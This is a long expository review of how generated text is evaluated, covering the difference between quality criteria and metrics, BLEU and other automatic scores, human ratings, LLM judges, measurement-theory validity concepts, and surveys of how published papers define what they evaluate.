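# Quality criteria and metrics in the evaluation of text generation systems

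## What has to be decided when generated text is evaluated

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of new or altered text by machine. Translation, summarisation and dialogue systems do this, as do large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone who builds or studies such a system has to find out whether its text is good, and that takes two separate decisions. The first is which qualities the text should have, such as being fluent, true or short. The second is how to measure those qualities. Practitioners (the people who research, build, deploy or evaluate these systems) often do not separate the two decisions.

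### Why generated text is hard to score

Generated text is harder to mark than a multiple-choice test because it seldom has one right answer that the marker can look up. Even in translation, where the source sentence fixes the meaning, the wording can vary enormously. Dreyer and Marcu (2012) measured this variation in *HyTER*. Their annotators took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, about 24 words long on average, and listed interchangeable English wordings phrase by phrase, so that software could combine the phrases into whole sentences. For a typical Arabic sentence, one annotator's phrases produced about 1.5 million translations, and all the annotators' phrases together produced about 210 billion.

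The count includes some ungrammatical combinations. Dreyer and Marcu also found that the lists omitted some independent human translations of the same sentences. On average, turning an independent translation into the nearest listed one took edits equal to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

Other tasks constrain the output even less. A user who asks a chatbot for a travel post about Hawaii specifies little beyond the topic. An evaluator cannot list the acceptable answers in advance, so they must decide what makes an answer acceptable.

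### From goal to threshold

*Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) describes how practitioners get from a goal for the system, such as helping people write fluently, to a measurement. They first choose quality criteria that reflect the goal. A quality criterion is an aspect of quality that the evaluator wants to know about, in this case the fluency of the output. They then choose an operationalisation, which is a procedure for measuring the criterion, such as a formula, a rating task for crowd workers or a count of user clicks. An operationalisation that yields a number is a metric. The distinction between criterion and metric comes from measurement theory in the social sciences, where researchers routinely have to infer things they cannot observe directly. The last decision is the threshold, the score at which a result counts as good enough.

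A company might use software that reads staff email and sends one-line notices about changed meetings. The goal is for people to turn up at the right time. The most important criterion for this goal is factual correctness, and fluency matters less. To measure factual correctness, the company could pay someone to check a sample of notices against the emails, use a formula to compare each notice with one that a person wrote, or count how many people arrive on the wrong day. These procedures differ greatly in cost and can give conflicting results. None of them sets the threshold, so the company must also decide how many wrong notices in a thousand it will accept.

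Thresholds often stay implicit. One of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees, asked about performance criteria, described making sure that the model's perplexity (a metric explained below) matched the best published figure. Others send a model to crowd workers only if its automatic scores are good, which sets a threshold on those scores whether or not anyone has justified it.

### Automatic metrics that use a reference

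Automatic metrics are scores that a computer calculates without a human judge. They are attractive because developers want to test changes to their systems every day, and human evaluation takes a lot of time. Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation for one large summarisation exercise would take over 3,000 hours of human work.

Most of the common metrics compare the output with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. The standard example is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, introduced for machine translation. The calculation uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, one counts the n-grams in the output that also occur in a reference and divides by the number of n-grams in the output. The result is the precision pₙ. A word can match only as many times as it occurs in any single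 reference. Without that rule, an output consisting of the word "the" seven times would get full marks against "the cat is on the mat"; with it, the output gets 2/7. Very short outputs need a further correction, because a fragment like "of the" may match perfectly, so the formula includes a brevity penalty, BP, that depends on the total length of the output, c, and of the reference, r:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

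BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

In the usual version of BLEU, each weight w is 1/4, so the score is the geometric mean of the four precisions multiplied by the penalty. ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. Its basic form divides the number of matching n-grams by the total number in the reference, whereas BLEU's precisions divide by the total number in the generated text.

Now suppose that the reference for a meeting notice is "the meeting was moved to Friday", and that two systems produce the following.

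| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | the meeting was moved to Monday | they rescheduled it for Friday |
| Matching words | 5 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Matching word pairs | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Matching three-word runs | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Matching four-word runs | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.82 |
| BLEU | 0.76 | 0 |
| ROUGE, single words | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| True? | No | Yes |

Text A would send people to the office on the wrong day, yet it scores far higher than text B. The scores are calculated correctly, but BLEU measures how much wording an output shares with the reference, not whether the output is accurate. The notice "a meeting was moved to Friday" gives the right day and has only a trivial slip in the first word, but it would also score 0.76. Extra references do not reliably help. If the evaluator adds text B's wording as a second reference, B scores 1, but A keeps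 its 0.76. If the evaluator instead adds the accurate sentence "the meeting was moved from Monday to Friday", A's score rises to 0.80 because "Monday" now matches.

Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU need only agree with human judgement on average over a whole test set, not on single sentences, because unlucky wordings should affect all systems alike and cancel out. That is a fair defence when the systems paraphrase about equally often, but it is weaker when one system keeps to the expected phrasing and gets details wrong while another rewords freely and gets them right. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives a real example from a 2005 evaluation, in which the source reported that an Iranian official would boycott a conference. One output omitted the boycott and still matched 27 words and 20 word pairs. The other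 had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and matched 24 words and 19 pairs. Two raters gave the first output 3 and 2 out of 5 for meaning, and the second 5 and 4.

Setting a threshold for BLEU is awkward because the score depends on the number of reference translations. The scale runs from 0 to 1, but on Papineni and colleagues' test set a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. A team that required 0.30 would have passed the translator with four references and failed the same translator with two. BLEU is safer for comparing systems on one fixed test. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023), a survey of evaluation problems, similarly argues that the field's evaluation techniques are built to pick the best model rather than to find out how good that model is.

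Later reference-based metrics rely less on exact wording. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so "rescheduled" can receive some credit as a match for "moved". Learned metrics use a model trained to reproduce human ratings. Gehrmann and colleagues doubt that this removes the difficulty, since a looser notion of similarity still depends on a small set of references. They also cite studies in which simple adversarial examples defeat the newer metrics too.

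### Automatic metrics that need no reference

Perplexity needs no reference for each input, only a body of text that the model did not see in training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its perplexity on a test text W of k words is the inverse of the probability it assigns to the whole text, adjusted for length:

perplexity(W) = P(w₁w₂…wₖ)^(−1/k)

Lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with a language that has only three words, all colours, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3, because it treats three words as equally likely at every step. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that already exists. Jurafsky and Martin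 warn that lower perplexity does not guarantee better translation or speech recognition, and that two models' perplexities are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical. Practitioners still use it as a measure of fluency. It would be of little use for the meeting notices, because without the email "Monday" is about as predictable an ending as "Friday".

Some metrics compare the output with the input. Quality estimation models, for instance, predict a rating from the source text and the output alone. Question-answering metrics use software to generate questions about the source, such as which day the meeting is on, and check whether the output gives the same answers. These metrics come much closer to the criterion the company cares about, if one of the questions is about the day.

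### Human evaluation

"Human evaluation" means any assessment by people, and it covers very different procedures. Zhou and colleagues' interviewees used the term for ratings by crowd workers, reviews by experts such as English teachers, feedback and clicks from users of a finished product, and their own reading of outputs, alone or with colleagues.

The choice of judges can unintentionally change the criterion. Papineni and colleagues asked two groups of ten people to rate the same English translations of Chinese sentences from 1 to 5. The native English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, rated one of two human translators above the other. The native Chinese speakers, who could also read the source, rated the two translators about equally. Papineni and colleagues' explanation is that the bilingual group paid more attention to meaning.

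Human scores also depend on what raters are asked. In the 2005 evaluation that Callison-Burch and colleagues describe, raters scored fluency from "incomprehensible" to "flawless English", then adequacy, which is how much of the reference's meaning the output conveys, from "none" to "all". Text A deserves top marks for fluency. A careful rater could reasonably give it "most", the second-highest mark, for adequacy, because only the day is wrong. So people can also give a false notice a high score if they are not asked whether it is true.

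All these ratings are intrinsic evaluations, in which people or formulas assess the text itself. An extrinsic evaluation measures what the text does for people carrying out a task, such as when the company counts who arrives on Friday. Extrinsic evaluation is closest to the goal, but Gehrmann and colleagues report that academic papers seldom include it.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare generated texts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms: picking the better of two answers, grading a single answer, and grading an answer with a correct solution for reference. Zheng and colleagues compared the choices of GPT-4, then a leading model, with votes by experts and by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where users put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for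 the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But its verdicts also depended on the order of the answers, which should not matter. When the researchers swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and the two other models they tested did worse. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which LLM judges often missed errors, including factual ones, that researchers had planted in texts.

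Newer judges are much better at plain questions of correctness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models a hard question, the true answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Average accuracy was 96.5%. This figure is slightly inflated, because for most items the verdict counted as right was the one that at least 90% of the judge set-ups had agreed on. Even so, a judge of this kind, given the reference, would very probably reject "Monday" and accept text B.

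The type of mistake varied with the prompt and the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models. In meeting notices, passing a wrong day does more harm than rejecting a right one, so two equally accurate judges could differ greatly in value. The evaluator still has to choose the criterion. A judge prompted only to pick the "better" notice will return a verdict even if the team has never decided what "better" means.

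### How researchers study these decisions

These methods are now used side by side. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found automatic metrics in about 95% of the 3,334 NLG papers it examined. Among the papers from 2025, 46% used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation. A survey of this size shows what researchers reported and how their habits change. It does not show why they chose a metric, and often does not show what the metric was for. Yang and colleagues could count how often a metric and a criterion occur in the same paper, but could not tell whether the metric was used to measure that criterion. The survey also leaves out evaluations that nobody wrote up, such as an afternoon spent reading outputs.

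Interviews and questionnaires can reveal evaluation decisions and the reasons behind them. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 61, and could ask what people wanted from a system before asking how they measured it. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for the profession as a whole. The percentage of respondents who believe a metric is reliable is also evidence of their opinions rather than of the metric's reliability.

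Determining whether the metric is reliable requires an experiment. Researchers collect outputs, ask people to rate them on a stated criterion, and check whether the metric ranks them in the same order. The results establish reliability only for the systems, languages and tasks tested. For example, Papineni and colleagues' first check of BLEU against human ratings covered three machine translation systems and two human translators, all working from Chinese into English. Because researchers choose the criterion beforehand, the experiment also cannot establish that the criterion suits the system's goal.

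## The distinction between criteria and metrics in measurement theory

Evaluators need to define what a metric should measure before they can check whether it does. Engineers, translation researchers and social scientists have each developed ways to separate the quality being evaluated from the number that represents it. These fields differ in how many steps they put between the two, and they use the same words for different steps.

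### Criterion, measure and method

Hirschman and Thompson present an early version of this distinction for language technology in *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing*, a handbook chapter from the 1990s. They describe three levels in evaluating a system's performance. The criterion is what the evaluator wants to know in the abstract, the measure is the property of the system that the evaluator reports to assess the criterion, and the method is how the evaluator determines the measure's value. In speech recognition, the criterion is recognition accuracy. One measure is the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The method is to have a person transcribe the speech and to run an agreed algorithm that compares the system's transcript with the person's.

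The chapter's general examples of criteria are precision, speed and error rate. Many practitioners would now call these metrics, since each name suggests a calculation. Hirschman and Thompson used "precision" to mean how well the documents returned by a search satisfy the need behind the query. They treated the percentage of returned documents that are relevant as one measure of it. A search that returns ten relevant documents, all repeating the same facts, would score 100% on this measure but might not meet the user's need. But Beth Sundheim, who wrote the next section of the same handbook, already listed precision as a metric and defined it by its formula.

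Hirschman and Thompson conceded that their distinction is "not hard and fast". The distinction is easy to overlook in speech recognition, where a careful transcript is close to the right answer, but no formula comes as close to what people mean by fluency.

The three levels also do not explain where a criterion comes from. Hirschman and Thompson use a separate heading, adequacy evaluation, to discuss whether a system suits a particular user, and they note that identifying the user's needs may take considerable work.

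### Criteria that follow from a context of use

ISO 9126, an international software standard first published in 1991, defines quality by a product's ability to satisfy "stated or implied needs". *Computer-Aided Specification of Quality Models for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Hovy, King and Popescu-Belis, 2002) describes how the standard divides software quality into six characteristics: functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. Evaluators break each characteristic down until they reach attributes they can measure. A metric then gives each attribute a value on a scale.

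Hovy and colleagues keep this value apart from the judgement of whether it is good enough. For a system S, a metric m produces a score, and a rating function r turns the score into a level of satisfaction. If the evaluator needs a single result, a further function combines the ratings, typically as a weighted sum:

overall(S) = w₁ × r₁(m₁(S)) + … + wₙ × rₙ(mₙ(S))

The context of use determines the weights, and a weight of zero removes an attribute that does not matter there.

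Machine translation researchers then filled in the standard for their own field. In *FEMTI*, King, Popescu-Belis and Hovy describe the result, a website with one classification of users' needs and another of system characteristics. The site links needs to characteristics, and characteristics to metrics. Evaluators tended to design every evaluation from scratch because no two contexts of use were alike, and King and colleagues wanted to change that.

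For an organisation that has to monitor large volumes of foreign text, for example, FEMTI rates speed and fidelity as important and style as not very important. Fidelity is the degree to which a translation conveys the information in the original without distortion. FEMTI lists thirteen ways of measuring it, including human ratings on scales of 4, 5, 9, 25 and 100 points, translating the output again, and BLEU.

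BLEU is an odd member of this list because it can score a false translation above a true one. King and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried to include everything and had spent comparatively little effort validating the metrics. Estrella, Popescu-Belis and Underwood, in *Finding the System that Suits you Best*, later added an interface that proposes criteria automatically. For someone buying a complete system to monitor outside texts, it suggests criteria including translation speed, ease of installation, adaptability and cost. The buyer still has to choose the metrics. FEMTI therefore gives good reasons to care about fidelity but no way to tell which of the thirteen metrics measures it.

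### Constructs and measurement models

Social scientists have long had to infer qualities they cannot observe, such as a person's socioeconomic status. They call these qualities constructs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) introduced computer scientists to their approach, measurement modelling, which Zhou and colleagues later used to frame their study of NLG practitioners. A measurement model links a construct to things researchers can observe. The simplest model of socioeconomic status equates it with income. This works tolerably for a chief executive and a barista, but it ranks an artist with a large fortune and a small income far too low.

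Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to biased software come from mismatches of this kind. Some American health systems use software to pick patients for extra care. Many of these programs rank patients by expected cost, on the assumption that greater need means greater expense. However, a sick person who has trouble getting care costs less than an equally sick person who gets it easily. In one program that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Users of BLEU also rely on a measurement model, although they seldom state it, in which a good translation shares many short runs of words with a human one.

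Jacobs and Wallach propose two kinds of test for such assumptions. Reliability concerns whether repeated measurements agree when the construct has not changed. They cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is hard to believe of a man with 26 years' experience. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, apply the standard formula for reliability to text generation. They treat a system's observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores, across systems, that comes from true differences:

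reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

A metric can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. BLEU gives the notice with the wrong day a score of 0.76 every time, while an LLM judge may give the same text different scores on different runs. Noise also limits the correlation between a metric and human ratings, which cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the metric has a reliability of 0.9 and the ratings only 0.5, the highest possible correlation is about 0.67. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.6 might blame the metric when the main cause is the low reliability of the ratings.

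The other kind of test is for construct validity, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a matter of degree and divide into seven aspects. The examples below apply these aspects to generated text.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | A factual-correctness metric that prefers the notice with the wrong day fails at a glance. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A count of grammatical errors covers only part of summary quality, because a summary can be grammatical and miss the main point. |
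| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | A coherence metric should rank summaries much as trained raters do when they judge coherence. |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores differ from measures of other constructs? | If coherence scores rise whenever a text gets longer, the metric may be measuring length. |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Fluency scores for translations should predict how long editors spend on the grammar. |
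| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out what people have good reason to believe? | Children's news should score as easier to read than insurance contracts. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | A company that selects chatbots for agreeableness may end up with one that never corrects its users. |

Content validity has three parts. The first is whether people agree on what the construct means. "Helpful" could mean doing what users ask or doing what is good for them, so the evaluator has to specify which. The second is whether the measure includes the right components, and the third is whether it combines them properly. If a metric averages fluency and accuracy, for instance, polished wording can make up for a false date.

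Jacobs and Wallach warn that convergent validity gives a false sense of security when the measure used for comparison has not itself been validated. BLEU and ROUGE both score the notice with the wrong day higher, but their agreement is weak evidence that it is the better notice, because both metrics are based on shared wording. Human ratings need checking too, and Xiao and colleagues suggest having several raters score the same outputs on, say, coherence and relevance. If each rater's coherence scores follow that rater's own relevance scores more closely than they follow other raters' coherence scores, both sets of scores probably reflect a single overall impression.

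### Four levels, and an error at each

These tests can show that something is wrong without showing whether the fault lies in the definition of the quality or in the procedure for measuring it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate the two with a four-level scheme adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a term. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that specifies the concept's observable signs and how they add up. The measurement instrument is the procedure for finding those signs, such as a set of instructions for raters or a classifier. The measurements are the values the instrument produces for particular outputs.

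Suppose a hospital uses a language model to rewrite discharge summaries, which patients take home, and wants each one to be "a discharge summary the patient can act on". The background concept includes everything people might mean by this phrase. A doctor thinks of patients taking the right tablets. A patient wants to know whom to ring at night. A woman who manages her father's medicines needs to follow the summary herself. The hospital introduces an error at this stage if it consults too few people, for example by asking only doctors and so overlooking the daughter's needs.

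The hospital then systematises the concept by deciding that patients can act on a summary if, after reading it, they can say what to do and when for every action the doctor has ordered. One man with heart failure has five actions: start a new tablet, stop an old one, weigh himself every morning, ring the ward if he gains two kilograms in three days, and have a blood test on Tuesday. His score is the share he gets right. If he misses only the instruction to stop the old tablet, he scores 4 out of 5, the same as if he missed only the weighing, although taking both drugs could be far more dangerous. Better questions will not correct this error, because it is in the hospital's definition.

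The next level is the instrument. A nurse questions each patient and checks the answers against the doctor's orders. A leading question could cause an error at this level. "You know to stop the old tablets, don't you?" will get a yes from a patient who missed the instruction, whereas "What will you do about your tablets?" probably will not.

A sound definition and sound questions can still yield bad measurements. If the printer drops the second page of every summary, patients can't give the date of a blood test listed there, so scores fall and the hospital wrongly blames the language model. Sampling causes a related problem, which Wallach and colleagues treat separately from the four levels. If the nurse questions only patients with a single new prescription, every score may be right, but the average will be a poor guide to how patients with twelve would score.

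Published evaluations of medical text have used easier substitutes for testing patients' understanding. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* describes a prompt designed to produce a summary "readable for a patient at a sixth grade reading level". *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* reports scores from three readability formulas and the opinions of 12 medical experts on 20 rewritten cardiology summaries. The experts agreed that the text was comprehensible for patients in 88% of ratings for one prompting method and 97% for another. These figures are encouraging, but they measure only what experts expect patients to understand.

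Understanding a text is also different from being able to act on it. The PEMAT checklist scores the two separately, each as the percentage of applicable items on which a rater agrees that the text does well. In *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*, the median score was 80% for understandability and 60% for actionability, against a recommended minimum of 70% for each. A hospital that treated the two as one criterion would have passed these texts. However, PEMAT scores do not record what patients do, because they are, as *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* cautions, experts' indications of clarity and practical usability.

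### Do researchers skip the definition?

Wallach and colleagues contend that machine learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their clearest examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. Both give a general definition of a stereotype and rely on crowd workers to apply it. The definitions do not specify whether a factually true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype, so workers have to decide for themselves and may disagree. Wallach and colleagues find some systematisation in tests of mathematical reasoning, whose designers usually indicate whether they are scoring final answers or steps of reasoning, even if they never fully define mathematical reasoning.

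*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, so most researchers do not skip the definition. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. These results better support the weaker criticism that researchers often write definitions that are not specific enough to guide measurement. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them read. Most of the tests also scored at least some answers by exact match, which is rarely possible with open-ended text.

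Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. Some researchers say that they already check their instruments against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues reply that the labels came from another instrument, which may have its own faults. Others say that adopting the framework will be a lot of work, and Wallach and colleagues agree. They ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are high, which implies that a team comparing two drafts of a prompt can gather less evidence than a hospital. They also don't expect evaluators to work through the levels in strict order. Evaluators often have to return to the definition because of cost and feasibility, and some teams building products on language models discover their criteria only by reading outputs.

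### The clash of vocabularies

These works use different terms for the same things and use "criterion" in several senses, so readers have to translate between them.

| Work | What the evaluator wants to know | How the evaluator finds out | Other uses of "criterion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirschman and Thompson | Criterion | Measure and method | |
| Hovy and colleagues | Quality characteristic | Metric | A rule for combining ratings |
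| Jacobs and Wallach | Construct | Operationalisation | |
| Wallach and colleagues | Background and systematised concept | Measurement instrument | |
| Xiao and colleagues | Construct | Metric | A trusted measure against which to check a metric |
| Bean and colleagues | Phenomenon | Task and metric | A rule for selecting test items |

Medical researchers use "criteria" in another sense. *Assessing the power of AI*, a comparison of dental leaflets written by language models, uses the word for the items on the PEMAT checklist.

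The everyday meaning of "criterion", a pass mark, causes the most trouble. Software teams write "acceptance criteria", which are conditions that a product must meet before release. Someone used to that meaning will take "What is your criterion for factual correctness?" as a request for a number, such as 95% of statements correct. The question will puzzle someone who follows Hirschman and Thompson, because factual correctness is the criterion. Zhou and colleagues' interviewee who answered a question about performance criteria by citing the best published perplexity was giving a pass mark. Such an answer does not show that the speaker confuses fluency with perplexity, because the speaker and the interviewer may just use the word differently. This complicates any attempt to count how many practitioners confuse criteria with metrics.

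### The operationalist objection

All these schemes assume that a quality is something more than the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman denied this in 1927, writing that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). His reasons were practical. His experiments reached pressures that broke every existing gauge, so he had to invent new ways of measuring them before he could say how high they were. An evaluator might reason similarly about text, since people disagree about what "quality" is, whereas BLEU on a fixed test set means one thing. On this view, the notice with the wrong day really is better in the BLEU sense, and there is no further quality that BLEU fails to measure.

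The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that operationalism makes every measure valid by definition. Asking whether BLEU is a good measure of translation quality would then be empty, yet researchers ask it and collect evidence on it. An operationalist could answer that they are only comparing one operation, BLEU, with another, a rating task. But that does not explain why researchers side with the raters when the two disagree, or why they would discard faithfulness ratings from people who could not read the source text. Researchers must have some idea of faithfulness that they use to judge both operations.

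Carl Hempel also objected that concepts would multiply without end. FEMTI's thirteen ways of measuring fidelity would define thirteen fidelities, and BLEU with two references would measure a different quality from BLEU with four. Bridgman accepted much of this. He would use one name for several operations if they gave the same results wherever more than one applied, but he regarded the shared name as a convenience. His caution makes more sense for generated text than for length. Rulers and light beams agree closely where their ranges overlap, but if two coherence metrics rank the same systems differently, an evaluator has good reason to suspect that they measure different things.

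Bridgman later admitted that his slogan went too far when taken out of context. A milder practice survived in psychology, where researchers use operational definitions as provisional tools that capture part of a concept. Text evaluators can do the same. A team may define "relevance" in its study as the average answer to one rating question. This is harmless as long as its conclusions are about those answers, but it becomes misleading when the team tells readers that its summaries are more relevant.

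The critics still need to explain what a concept contains beyond its measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. Denny Borsboom requires that the quality really exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions drawn from a score. For Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other things. If patients can act on their discharge summaries, for example, they should miss fewer blood tests and make fewer calls to ask about their tablets. These expected relations give the concept content beyond the nurse's questions, and the hospital can check whether they hold.

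Freiesleben favours the network for capabilities such as reasoning, because it is hard to show that a language model has reasoning as an inner attribute. This is less difficult for the qualities of a text, because people can read the text themselves. Kane's approach may be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to release its software, since the hospital mainly needs to know whether the scores justify the decision. The accounts are compatible, and Freiesleben notes proposals to combine them.

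### When the measure is almost the aim

Operationalism is most persuasive when there is little to infer. If an editor wants summaries of under 100 words, a word count shows whether a summary meets the limit. Engagement can seem just as simple to measure. A company that earns money from advertisements beside its chatbot may want people to spend more time there. It can record that time directly and would gain little from debating the construct of engagement.

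Jacobs and Wallach's discussion of height suggests that even such cases involve choices. Height is about as observable as a property can be, but someone still has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and standing height is the wrong measurement for placing a wheelchair user's kitchen counter. Direct records can also mislead. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month period, so a person paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. A chatbot company that counts minutes must similarly decide how to treat a chat left open overnight.

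How close the measure is to the aim also depends on who uses it. For the advertising department, minutes are nearly the whole aim. The designers may use "engagement" to mean that people find the chatbot worth their time. Minutes are an ambiguous measure of that, because people stay longer when the answers interest them and also when they have to repeat a question.

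## Surveys of what published papers say they evaluate

Measurement theory gives researchers good reasons to define a quality before they measure it, and their papers show how often they report doing so. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examines two decades of papers to find which qualities researchers asked people to judge and how they asked.

### From 204 names to 71 criteria

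Howcroft and colleagues started with all 578 papers published from 2000 to 2019 at the field's main specialist venues, the International Natural Language Generation Conference and the European workshop that later merged with it. They skimmed the headings and searched for "human", "subject" and "eval", which left 217 possibly relevant papers. After closer reading, they kept the 165 that assessed outputs against a stated or implied quality criterion, using either people's judgements or measurements such as task times. The sample covers specialist work from before ChatGPT and leaves out the many text generation papers at larger, more general conferences.

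The annotators recorded 16 attributes. Four describe the system: its language, input, output and task. Another four describe the criterion: the paper's name for it, the paper's definition, the annotator's paraphrase of what the evaluation actually assessed, and a normalised name shared by all evaluations of the same thing. The other eight describe how the criterion was operationalised, including the question put to evaluators, the form of their answers and the size of the scale. Suppose a paper reports "fluency" on a five-point scale, but the raters' question was "How grammatical is this text?" The annotators would enter "fluency" as the paper's name and "grammaticality" as the normalised name, and record the question and the scale separately.

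The 165 papers contained 478 evaluations, almost three per paper, each of a single criterion. The papers used 204 names for these criteria. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by their definitions and questions into 71 criteria that they considered distinct.

The papers often left out information the annotators needed. Researchers did not define the criterion in 279 of the 478 evaluations (58%), omitted the question or prompt in 311 (65%) and did not name the criterion in 98 (21%). In five papers, the annotators could not tell how the evaluators had given their answers. Annotating one paper still took 25 to 30 minutes in the final round, mostly because the information was hard to find. The count of missing definitions includes any team that wrote a careful definition but cut it from the paper to save space.

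### The same word for different qualities

"Fluency" was among the most common names in the papers, but as a normalised criterion it tied for seventh, with 17 evaluations. Many researchers who reported fluency had measured something else. Howcroft and colleagues list how many different readings they found for each name, including readings that combine criteria.

| Name in the papers | Readings | Examples of what the evaluations assessed |
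|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | Fluency; grammaticality; readability; resemblance to human writing |
| Readability | 10 | Readability; fluency; usefulness for a task |
| Coherence | 8 | Coherence; order of the content; fluency together with grammaticality |
| Clarity | 4 | Clarity; understandability; correctness of content relative to the input |

The published list for fluency contains one combination twice, so 14 may be the safer figure. The same data also contain different names for one criterion. "Correctness", "accuracy", "informativeness" and "clarity" each meant, in at least one paper, that the content was correct relative to the input. Someone searching the literature for ways to detect a wrong day in a meeting notice would need to look under all four names.

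A companion paper by Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, quotes the mismatched definitions. One team defined fluency as the extent to which a sentence is "in proper, grammatical English". Another gave nearly the same definition for grammaticality. A third said its coherence ratings measured a conversation's "grammaticality and fluency". The terms "dialogue efficiency", "usefulness", "task completion" and "productivity" all meant how useful a text was in completing a task.

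Some evaluations ask about several criteria in one question. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that each referred to between two and four criteria. If a rater scores how "grammatical and readable" a text is, a 3 out of 5 could mean faultless grammar but poor readability, or the opposite. Asking separate questions does not always solve the problem. Belz and colleagues cite correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between ratings of apparently unrelated criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning, in studies that had asked about each one separately to keep them distinct. Raters may have given one overall impression twice, or the systems that wrote more readable text may also have preserved meaning better, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which.

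### How far to trust the count

Nine of the researchers annotated the papers, and they often disagreed about the criterion. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because an annotator could assign several labels to one evaluation, the researchers used a measure of disagreement that gives partial credit for shared labels. If one annotator chooses "grammaticality" and another chooses "grammaticality" and "fluency", they share one of two labels, so their disagreement is one half.

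In a first test on ten papers from outside the sample, alpha for the criterion was 0.20. The team then revised its instructions and tried ten other papers. Alpha was 0.12 for the nine annotators working alone and 0.19 for pairs who had to settle on a joint answer. The five annotators who agreed best with everyone else reached 0.25, so their disagreement was still three quarters of what chance would produce. The same five agreed much more on the system's task (0.71) and the type of rating scale (0.64).

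If specialists with written guidelines cannot agree on what an evaluation assessed, an ordinary reader should not assume that two fluency scores are comparable. The annotation scheme also contributed to the disagreement. Annotators had to choose among dozens of overlapping labels, and Howcroft and colleagues acknowledge that assigning several labels to one name made agreement harder to reach. If one annotator chose "readability" and another chose "understandability", that counted as a disagreement, though the difference might not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a study assessed the writing or the facts.

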